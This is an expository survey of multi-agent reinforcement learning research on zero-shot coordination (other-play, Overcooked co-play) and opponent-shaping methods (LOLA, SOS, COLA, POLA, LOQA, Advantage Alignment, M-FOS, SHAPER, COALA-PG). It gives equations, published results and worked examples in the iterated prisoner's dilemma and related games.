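Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and they get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because both copies of the agent can learn to pick it during training. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so another training run may well settle on a different one. Two agents from separate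 runs match one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. They would match every time if both picked the 0.9 lever.

Their method, other-play, changes what the agent maximises. If *J*(π¹, π²) is the return when the two seats use policies π¹ and π², self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises the average of

*J*(π¹, φ(π²))

over all symmetries φ. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game that changes nothing important, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In training, each player sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so a convention that depends on an arbitrary label stops paying. In the lever game, this leaves 0.9 as the best choice.

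Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players must play cards in order, using a limited supply of hints about colour and number, and can score up to 25 points. The symmetries are permutations of the five colours. The researchers trained 12 agents for each method, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. In two of the methods, the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

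| Training method | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair of self-play agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Such agents score almost perfectly when paired with copies of themselves but almost nothing when paired with each other. The gap can be smaller. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Card prediction also closed most of the gap without other-play, apparently by making agents rely more on what the hints literally revealed.

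*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) finds the same problem in a tiny version of Hanabi, where one player sees a hand and has two signals to describe it. Thirty training runs arrived at different meanings for the signals, and agents from runs with different conventions failed when paired. The problem therefore doesn't require a complicated game or a large network.

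Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, each of whom played one game with an other-play agent and one with the earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. This is encouraging but preliminary, and other-play may not account for the whole difference because the agents came from different training projects.

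Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. It can't remove conventions that relabelling leaves unchanged. For example, one trained agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The theoretical guarantee that no learning rule does better than other-play assumes that the partner uses it too.

### Cooking with people

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and poker without training with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success need not carry over to teamwork. An agent does better than it planned when an opponent makes an unexpected mistake, but when a teammate does something unexpected, both may lose.

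Researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. They trained some agents in self-play and others with a model of a human player, a network trained on recorded games to predict people's moves. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second human model that no agent had trained with. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

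Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned how the self-play agents behaved and worked around it. The human model couldn't adapt, so tests with it probably overstate how badly self-play agents do with people.

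Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, show that self-play can also be used to fix this problem. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents separately in self-play and saves each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learns to work with all 96 saved versions, which no longer change, so it has to do all the adapting.

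The 32 separate runs supply different conventions, and the early versions supply partners who play badly. The unskilled partners mattered a great deal. With a human model, the new agent helped deliver 10.6 soups per game if it had trained with all the versions, but only 4.7 if it had trained with the finished ones alone. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Self-play agents therefore struggle with people partly because their conventions differ and partly because they have never met a partner who makes mistakes.

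In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play or with a model of human play, and participants preferred the co-play agent as a partner. But Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that 32 training runs may not cover the conventions of a more complicated game.

Some habits may never appear, however many self-play runs there are. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. Every self-play agent learns to make it, so an agent trained with them gets in the way of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent called CoMeDi on a varied set of conventions instead of relying on chance to produce them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored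 higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was weak (*p* = 0.045). The convention that ordinary self-play found suited people in about half of the situations where conventions mattered.

### Work from 2026

Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent in many different kitchens might lead self-play to produce more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this idea with a varied set of partners. Its method, CECP, outscored fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and other existing methods in the five original kitchens, both in cross-play and with models of human players. The comparison also included games with 73 people in two of the kitchens. Training across many kitchens does not remove the need for varied partners, because agents trained this way still behaved differently from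 one another in the same situation.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies the same question in large language models. One of its tests adapts the tiny Hanabi game so that two conventions earn equal rewards and a third option is safe but earns a smaller reward, much like the lever game. Unlike the agents in the earlier studies, language models start with habits learned from human text, which could give two models that have never played together a shared reason to choose the same convention.

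### Symmetry and control

Self-play with a single policy assumes that the same policy suits both players. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma because the players have the same moves and payoffs. If one firm in a market had lower costs than the other, a shared table would mix estimates that should differ between the firms. A trainer could tell the policy which firm it was playing, but the policy could then learn to behave differently in each role, and the two players would no longer change in the same way at the same time.

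Self-play also requires control over both sides' training. A developer has that control in a simulator, but two competing firms normally don't share a table, and neither can make the other's policy change whenever its own does. After training, the agent can influence a stranger only through its responses. With *g* = 1.8, a stranger who always defects against a Pavlov agent earns 2.9 per round on average but would earn 3.6 by cooperating, so it has a reason to change. An agent that had learned to cooperate unconditionally, by maximising the pair's combined payoff, would do just as well against its copy in training, but the same defector would earn 3.8 per round from it indefinitely, more than the 3.6 it would earn by cooperating.

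## Anticipating the other agent's next update

Self-play makes an agent's partner change along with it, but only while one trainer controls both. An agent can also influence what a separately trained partner learns, but independent learning leaves this influence out of the agent's update. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds a term to the update to account for it. Two LOLA agents usually learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, even though each maximises only its own reward.

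### The extra term

An independent learner raises V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent raises its return against the policy it expects the other agent to have one update later:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∂V²(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ².

Here Δθ² is the step agent 2 would take as an independent gradient learner, and η is the step size agent 1 assumes. Δθ² depends on θ¹ because agent 1's behaviour affects which changes would raise agent 2's return.

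If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ · ∂V¹/∂θ².

The second part is what agent 1 stands to gain or lose from agent 2's step. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update, in which δ is agent 1's own step size:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + δη · (∂V¹/∂θ²)ᵀ · ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ².

This is the independent learner's update plus a shaping term, the last one, which multiplies two quantities. The factor ∂V¹/∂θ² measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's policy. The mixed second derivative ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches agent 2 to benefit agent 1.

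This formula omits a term that appears in the full derivative because ∂V¹/∂θ² also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues dropped that term to focus on the influence over agent 2's learning. Some later versions keep it.

In games with no formula for the return, the agent estimates the second derivative from sampled play. For each reward that agent 2 receives, the estimate combines the log-probability gradients of both agents' moves up to that point. It is correct on average but noisy.

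### A small example

A hand calculation, which doesn't come from the LOLA paper, shows how the shaping term produces reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 has no memory and cooperates at rate *q*. Agent 1 cooperates with probability *a* after agent 2 defects and *a* + *D* after it cooperates, so *D* is agent 1's reciprocity and its overall rate of cooperation is *a* + *Dq*. With Foerster's payoffs and no discounting, the average rewards per round are

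V¹ = −2 + 2*q* − (*a* + *Dq*) and V² = −2 + 2(*a* + *Dq*) − *q*.

The naive gradient for *D* is −*q*, because reciprocating means cooperating more often, and each extra act of cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by one point. An independent learner therefore becomes less reciprocal whenever its partner cooperates at all.

Now consider what agent 2 would learn. Its own gradient is 2*D* − 1, which is positive only above the familiar threshold of 1/2. Raising *D* by a small amount raises this gradient by twice that amount. Each unit of extra cooperation from agent 2 is worth 2 − *D* to agent 1, which receives 2 but gives back *D* by reciprocating. The shaping term is the product of these effects and the assumed step, 2η(2 − *D*), so the complete gradient for *D* is

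−*q* + 2η(2 − *D*).

At *q* = 0.5 and *D* = 0, this equals −0.5 + 4η, so reciprocity grows when η exceeds 0.125. Keeping the term that Foerster dropped would lower this threshold to 0.1.

The shaping term doesn't change the gradient for *a*, because cooperating equally after a defection and after a cooperation gives agent 2 no reason to change. The gradient stays at −1, so *a* falls to zero. If *D* meanwhile rises to 1, agent 1 responds to its partner as tit-for-tat does.

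A step size just above 0.125 isn't enough to sustain full cooperation. Once agent 2 always cooperates, reciprocating means giving up twice as much payoff as before, and *D* stays above 1/2 only if η exceeds 1/3. An agent that assumes its partner learns slowly will see too little future benefit in reciprocating.

### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA with naive learning in the IPD, using 50 training runs of each. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact derivatives averaged −1.06 per round, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. Full cooperation would give −1. With sampled derivatives, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17, and their results varied more between runs. Most LOLA agents learned policies that resembled tit-for-tat.

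LOLA has no built-in preference for cooperation. In matching pennies, one player's win is the other's loss, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. LOLA agents reached this equilibrium in nearly every run, while naive learners kept adopting predictable strategies that their opponents could exploit.

In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents learned to pick up were their own colour, whereas naive agents took coins regardless of colour. These LOLA agents could read the parameters of each other's neural networks. When each had to model the other from its observed moves instead, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. Many different sets of network parameters produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't recover its partner's parameters by watching it play, and errors in the model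 make the shaping term less accurate.

LOLA also has to be worth adopting for an agent that cares only about its own reward. The table gives the average rewards per round for different pairings in the IPD, with the row agent's reward first. Second-order LOLA assumes that the partner also uses LOLA.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner | Second-order LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
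| LOLA agent | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whether its partner is naive or uses LOLA. Against a LOLA partner, switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers an agent's reward from −1.04 to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues take these results as a first sign that two LOLA agents have no reason to switch to another learning rule that follows local gradients. They did not test an opponent that searches more widely for ways to exploit LOLA. When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, the LOLA agent earns the larger share, but the naive learner still does better than it would with another naive learner.

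LOLA also achieved the highest average reward in an IPD tournament against several older learning algorithms, including a naive Q-learner. It finished near the middle in matching pennies.

### When both agents expect the other to yield

Two LOLA agents each predict that the other will take a naive step, and both predictions are wrong. In the IPD this error does little harm, but elsewhere it can make both agents worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate the problem with two cyclists who face opposite ways on a tandem. They push with forces *x* and *y*, and each tries to minimise a loss:

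L¹ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and L² = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

Two agents on a tandem bicycle pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Each wants to pedal forwards, but both suffer unless their forces nearly cancel. Naive learners stop at *x* + *y* = 1, where their losses add up to zero. A LOLA agent, which anticipates its partner's next gradient step, calculates that pushing harder will make the partner ease off. Both agents therefore push harder, and neither eases off as expected. With the learning rate and the assumed step both set to 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

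In an older method called LookAhead, each agent predicts the other's next step but treats it as fixed. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to stable solutions if it starts close enough to them and takes small steps. However, LookAhead agents mostly defect in the IPD. In the example above, the LookAhead gradient for *D* is minus the partner's predicted rate of cooperation, so reciprocity still falls. Reciprocity grows only if agent 1 accounts for its own effect on what agent 2 learns.

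Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) combines the two methods by adding the shaping term to the LookAhead update with a weight *p* between 0 and 1. If the shaping term strongly opposes the LookAhead update, SOS reduces *p* until the combined update no longer opposes LookAhead. SOS also reduces *p* sharply when the ordinary gradients are close to zero, so that the agents can settle there. It has the same kind of convergence guarantee as LookAhead, and in the IPD it learns tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. In the tandem game it brings the average loss back to zero.

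The guarantee doesn't cover which solution the agents reach. Naive gradients vanish at mutual defection too, so Letcher and colleagues set the cut-off for small gradients low to keep shaping from fading out near poor solutions. SOS agents still assume that their partners learn naively.

### Making the predictions agree

One could try to correct that assumption with higher-order LOLA. Second-order LOLA expects a LOLA partner, third-order LOLA expects a second-order partner, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, both agents' predictions become correct. But *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proves that they need not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate (the assumed step size) of 1, if the cyclists start at *x* + *y* = 1, the naive update is 0, the LOLA update is 4, and the second- and third-order updates are 12 and 28.

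The paper's own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), avoids this sequence. It trains two neural networks, one per agent. Each network takes both agents' parameters as input and outputs an update for its own agent. Training reduces the difference between each network's update and the correct LOLA step given the other network's update. When that difference is zero, each agent has predicted the other's update correctly.

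Willi and colleagues prove that even agents with consistent updates can move away from every stable solution of the tandem game. Earlier researchers had blamed this failure on each agent's false assumption that its partner is naive, but the proof rules out that simplest explanation. An agent can predict its partner's update perfectly and still be arrogant, pushing too hard because it expects its push to influence that update.

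COLA helps in some other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and both suffer badly if neither swerves. At high look-ahead rates, SOS and the Taylor-expanded form of LOLA crash, while COLA swerves. The version of LOLA that differentiates the anticipated return exactly also swerves, so the Taylor approximation must be part of the problem in this game.

The look-ahead rate matters more than consistency in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). At a rate of 0.03, every method that Willi and colleagues tested learned to defect. At a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best possible total reward, with a noisy strategy that somewhat resembled tit-for-tat. The small example shows the same pattern, but its thresholds don't carry over to their experiments because the policies there are parameterized differently.

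### The choice of parameters

LOLA's results depend on how the programmer writes down a policy. In the small example, agent 2's parameter was its probability of cooperating, *q*. If the parameter were instead the log-odds of cooperating, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), as is common in practice, the same policies would be available, but a naive step of the same size in log-odds would change *q* by less. At *q* = 0.5, the shaping term would be 16 times smaller, and the η at which agent 1 starts to become reciprocal would rise from 0.125 to 2.

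*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) removes this dependence with a method called POLA. Each agent looks for a new policy that does well against the other's anticipated policy, with a penalty for changing its own behaviour too much. It assumes that the other agent updates in the same way. Because the penalty measures the difference between policies, not parameters, an idealised version of POLA gives the same new policy however the policy is parameterised. Replacing POLA's objectives with first-order approximations and penalising changes in parameters instead gives LOLA.

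This helps when an agent can observe only its partner's moves. A LOLA agent would have to guess how its partner's policy is parameterised, and its update would depend on that guess. A POLA agent can use any model that reproduces the partner's behaviour, though it must still predict how the partner learns.

### Looking too far ahead

LOLA anticipates only one update by its partner. Meulemans and colleagues tested longer lookahead with LOLA-DiCE, a later version in which the agent simulates several naive updates by its partner and differentiates through all of them. Pairs that looked a few updates ahead learned to cooperate in the IPD, but pairs that looked many updates ahead earned low rewards, even with exact gradients.

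The LOLA agents earned low rewards because each had learned to extort the other. To test whether they had instead gone back to always defecting, Meulemans and colleagues took a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps, stopped it from learning, and trained a new naive agent against it. The naive agent learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which indicated extortion.

A second calculation by hand, using the small example, makes this plausible. Agent 2 starts at *q* = 0.5, η is 0.5, *a* stays at zero, and agent 1 chooses the *D* that maximises its reward after agent 2 has learned.

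| Steps anticipated | Agent 1's best reciprocity | Agent 1's anticipated reward | Agent 2's anticipated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.525 | −0.525 | −1.95 |

After only one learning step, agent 2's cooperation depends heavily on how strongly agent 1 reciprocates, so agent 1 does best by reciprocating fully. Over 20 steps, even a slight incentive brings agent 2 to full cooperation, and agent 1 would get nothing in return for reciprocating more. The second row is close to the most unequal split that the folk theorem allows. That split depends on a partner that keeps learning naively for all 20 steps, which another LOLA agent doesn't do.

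Meulemans and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the simulated learner moves from the other LOLA agent's actual policy, where it starts. After a few look-ahead steps it is still close to that policy, so each agent also learns how to respond to a partner that is itself trying to extort, which pushes both towards cooperation. After many steps it is too far from that policy for the agents to learn this response. To test this explanation, the researchers added back the ordinary gradient against the partner's current policy, and agents with many look-ahead steps then did better.

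This suggests a different explanation for LOLA's original success. The shaping term on its own favours extortion, and the agents cooperate when neither can extort the other. LOLA cooperated partly because it predicted only a short way ahead, even though that looks like a crude approximation.

### Influencing the other agent's values

Differentiating through another agent's update is expensive, especially if its policy is a large network, and the agent has to simulate successive updates in order. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a way to shape the other agent without simulating its updates at all. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) assumes that the other agent already favours actions with higher values. At state *s*, it models the probability that agent 2 chooses action *b* as

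π²(*b* | *s*) = exp Q²(*s*, *b*) / Σ exp Q²(*s*, *b*′),

where Q² is agent 2's expected return from an action and the sum runs over all its possible actions *b*′. Agent 1 affects these values through the way it responds later. In the IPD with γ = 0.96, a memoryless partner loses 1 by cooperating and gets back 1.92 times agent 1's reciprocity in the next round. Under LOQA's assumption, the partner cooperates about 27% of the time if agent 1 never reciprocates and about 72% of the time if it fully reciprocates.

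The LOQA update contains the usual policy-gradient term and a second term that makes agent 2's helpful actions more likely by raising their value to agent 2. The agent estimates these values from sampled rewards, so it needs only first derivatives, but it must know or estimate agent 2's rewards.

LOQA learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in the IPD. In a version of the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators, and lost only 0.05 per step to an agent that took every coin. POLA agents resisted exploitation about as well but needed eight hours of training, compared with two for LOQA on the same type of processor. Aghajohari and colleagues compared LOQA with POLA and a meta-learning method because they knew of no others that learned reciprocal cooperation in this game. They did not include LOLA. About 80% of the coins LOLA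 agents picked up were their own colour, but this doesn't show whether the agents would retaliate.

LOQA agents trained in self-play and against saved earlier versions of themselves, so they differed from independent learners in more than their update rule. Without either of these additions, they cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit. In the IPD, long training also weakened their retaliation. Once both agents always cooperated, they no longer encountered defections and had little chance to practice responding to them.

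### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the method further. An advantage is the difference between the return expected after particular actions and the average return expected from that situation. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time *t* with

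A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ,

where the sum covers all earlier times *k* < *t*, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Agent 1 therefore takes into account how its present action affects agent 2, weighted by how well their earlier interaction went for agent 1.

The reasoning starts from the same assumption as LOQA. Agent 2's current reward contributes to the value of its earlier actions. If those actions benefited agent 1, agent 1 should reward agent 2 now so that agent 2 values them more highly. If they harmed agent 1, agent 1 should reduce agent 2's reward so that agent 2 values them less.

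The table shows this calculation, done by hand, for one decision in Foerster's game. It includes only the immediate effect of agent 1's move, relative to cooperating half the time, and sets βγ to 0.9.

| Sum of agent 1's past advantages | Agent 1's move | A¹ₜ | A²ₜ | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| +1 | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| −1 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | −1.4 |
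| −1 | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | +1.4 |

An ordinary policy-gradient learner would use the A¹ₜ column and learn to defect in both situations. With the modified advantage, it learns to cooperate after being treated well and defect after being treated badly. PPO can use the modified advantage without any other change to the algorithm.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, apart from a weighting factor. They also prove that LOLA's update multiplies the two agents' advantages under a special condition on the partner's parameters. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents with a memory of the whole game learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that took every coin. Piche and colleagues later used the method with language models. Other researchers have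 had trouble reproducing some of the results for both LOQA and Advantage Alignment.

The new term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment won't move agents away from one. This prevents the overshooting that LOLA shows in the tandem game. But the term also won't move two agents out of mutual defection once they have fully settled into it, so cooperation depends on what happens earlier in training.

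### Shaping investors and companies

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy facing climate change over 100 years. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Spending by any company makes damaging events less likely for all of them. With more than two agents, each agent's shaping term adds up the advantages of all the other agents.

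The default simulation was hardly a social dilemma, because reducing climate risk was so expensive that even the group as a whole barely benefited. The researchers therefore made each unit of that spending 70 times as effective. In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without an added reward for environmentally responsible investment. It also reduced climate risk to the lowest level possible in the simulation.

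The comparison shows more about coordination than about the temptation to defect. Independent learners fail in the IPD because they contribute too little, but here the PPO agents without added rewards spent too much on reducing climate risk. The Advantage Alignment agents did better by spending less, sharing the cost and acting when the risk was rising. Unlike the PPO agents, the Advantage Alignment agents also trained in self-play, with one policy for all companies and another for all investors. Duque and colleagues compared the better version of each method, because self-play made PPO worse, so the separate effect of the shaping term is uncertain.

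They also give a reason why Advantage Alignment may favour cooperation early in training. The agent measures advantages against a learned estimate of its expected return. While policies are improving, this estimate lags behind, so returns tend to exceed it. Past advantages are then positive on average, and the agent gives positive weight to what benefits the others, whatever they did. At a certain weight, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of everyone's rewards. The effect fades as the estimate catches up.

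If this explanation is right, some of the early cooperation comes from estimation error rather than reciprocity. Estimation error can't account for everything, because PPO agents that explicitly maximised summed rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment still found it with larger groups, possibly because each agent could more easily tell which of its own actions had helped.

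## Meta-learning over the other agent's whole course of learning

An agent can learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes a partner over a hundred updates, whereas LOLA calculates the partner's next few updates from an assumed formula. The researcher has the agent play against a learner from the learner's first update to its last, then restarts the learner and repeats this many times. Agents trained this way exploit naive learners far more thoroughly than LOLA does. Getting two of them to cooperate is harder, and in the experiments below it took either naive learners in the training pool or a shared reward.

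### The meta-game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the opponent's course of learning as a game, the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the original game. The state consists of both agents' current policies. Agent 1's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. The opponent then updates its policy, and the next step begins. Here, a lifetime is a complete run from the opponent's starting policy to its last update.

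Agent 1 maximises its expected total over the lifetime, Σ V¹(θ¹ₘ, θ²ₘ), where *m* counts episodes. Between episodes, the opponent's policy changes according to

θ²ₘ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₘ, θ²ₘ),

where f is its learning rule. The opponent's policy keeps changing, but f stays the same throughout training. The same state and action therefore always lead to the same next state (or the same distribution of next states, if learning is noisy). This is exactly what ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning requires. The agent doesn't need to know f or differentiate through it. If it can't see the opponent's policy, the problem is still a single-agent one, but the agent needs memory to infer that policy from past moves.

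The earlier LOLA example shows what planning over a lifetime adds. Agent 2 cooperates at rate *q*, and agent 1 cooperates only in return, with probability *D*. After each episode, *q* changes by η(2*D* − 1) but stays between 0 and 1. The table gives a hand calculation for a lifetime of 20 episodes, with *q* starting at 0.5 and η at 0.1.

| Agent 1's plan | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward |
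|---|---|---|
| Never reciprocate | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Always reciprocate fully | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Best plan | −0.66 | −1.96 |

The best plan has three phases. Agent 1 reciprocates fully for five episodes, which brings *q* to 1. It then holds *D* at 0.5 for twelve episodes, just enough to keep agent 2 from learning to defect. In the last three episodes it always defects, because agent 2 has too little time left to unlearn its cooperation. Agent 2 averages −2.9 in those episodes, well below the −2 it would get from mutual defection.

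### M-FOS

M-FOS, the method Lu and colleagues propose, plays this meta-game directly. In the IPD, a small neural network takes both agents' latest policies as input and outputs the five probabilities of its own next policy. A lifetime lasts 100 updates. The researchers trained the network with PPO and also with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring networks and randomly alters them.

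Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, even though it had a perfect model of the learner's update. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection, and the learner's rate of cooperation rose and fell in response.

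A learner that always defected would get at least −2, so M-FOS must be benefiting from how slowly gradient learning reacts. Lu and colleagues checked this with an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy and computes a near-perfect reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, now with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

For each opponent, Lu and colleagues report the result from whichever training method did better, and the choice of method affects the results greatly. M-MAML meta-learns only its starting policy, which ends up close to tit-for-tat, and then follows its naive gradient. Each cell in the table gives M-FOS's reward first.

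| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA, but PPO settled near mutual cooperation with it. A problem that is single-agent in principle can still be hard to search, so an opponent may be exploitable even when an algorithm fails to exploit it.

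The opening policy can matter too. In Chicken, after a single update, LOLA tends to commit to driving straight. M-FOS started each lifetime with a random policy and lost to LOLA, averaging −0.94. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

A policy for the Coin Game has too many parameters for a network to read and output directly, so one recurrent network instead reads the games of the last episode and outputs a short list of numbers. A separate recurrent network takes these numbers as an extra input and chooses the moves. This version earned a total of 44.3 points against a PPO agent, which lost 24.6 points.

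### SHAPER

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) found that one network could do both jobs. Its agent, SHAPER, is a recurrent network that observes the game and chooses moves like any other player. SHAPER's memory lasts for the whole lifetime, while the opponent's memory resets after every episode. SHAPER's parameters stay fixed during a lifetime, but its behaviour can change as its memory changes.

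The researchers trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the network's parameters, scores each over complete lifetimes, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored best. It doesn't require computing a gradient through the lifetime.

In an IPD with finite episodes, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round and the naive learners it faced averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 in the same test. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3, which is close to SHAPER's result, so the learners must have kept cooperating while SHAPER defected almost all the time. One possible reason is that policy-gradient learners change very slowly once their policies are nearly deterministic. If so, the result depends on a weakness that a more exploratory opponent might not have.

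Memory within an episode lets an agent retaliate, and memory across episodes lets it notice how the opponent is learning. To test the value of memory across episodes, Khan and colleagues used an opponent that stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER then defected, which is the best reply to a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector, and averaged −0.8. A version without memory across episodes kept trying to shape the opponent after it had stopped learning, and averaged −1.25.

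SHAPER's behaviour was less one-sided in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and one then fires a beam at the other to start a round. The coins an agent holds determine how likely it is to cooperate in that round.

| Agent facing a naive learner | Agent's reward per episode | Naive learner's reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
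| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Another naive learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

SHAPER achieved this partly by taking most of the coins early in the lifetime, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with mostly cooperate coins, and the rewards for collecting them reinforced that behavior. SHAPER therefore influenced the learner by responding to its choices and also by limiting its options, which no agent can do in the IPD.

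Khan and colleagues also argue that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. A well-trained agent can grab every coin before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner never learns to play. The board also often reveals what has just happened. For example, when two agents and a coin are on the same square, one agent has nearly always just gone for the other's coin. In their version of the game, an agent without memory scored 5.4 per episode, against SHAPER's 4.6. M-FOS's high score in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to track its opponent's learning.

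### COALA-PG and the opponent's batch

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), by Meulemans and colleagues, also uses one recurrent network with a memory that spans the lifetime, but it trains the network with a policy gradient instead of random changes. To compute the gradient correctly, the method has to account for how many games the opponent learns from at once.

A naive learner usually plays a batch of *B* games in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. A single move by the meta-learner can change that update by an amount proportional to 1/*B*. But the naive learner then uses its updated policy in all *B* games, so this small effect occurs *B* times.

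COALA-PG makes a move more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. It adds the remaining rewards of the current episode in that game to the rewards of all later episodes in all *B* parallel games, then divides the total by *B*. It sums the resulting contributions over the games because averaging them would make the signal about the opponent's learning vanish in large batches.

Suppose *B* is 16, and that cooperating in one game loses the agent 1 point now but teaches the opponent something worth 0.1 points to the agent in each of the 16 games later. The total gain is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the agent should cooperate. A method that counts only later rewards in the same game gives 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and trains the agent to defect. The M-FOS update also gives −0.9, because it averages later rewards over the batch but counts the immediate loss in full. Both rules would favour cooperation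 here only if the lesson's total value were more than 16 times the immediate loss.

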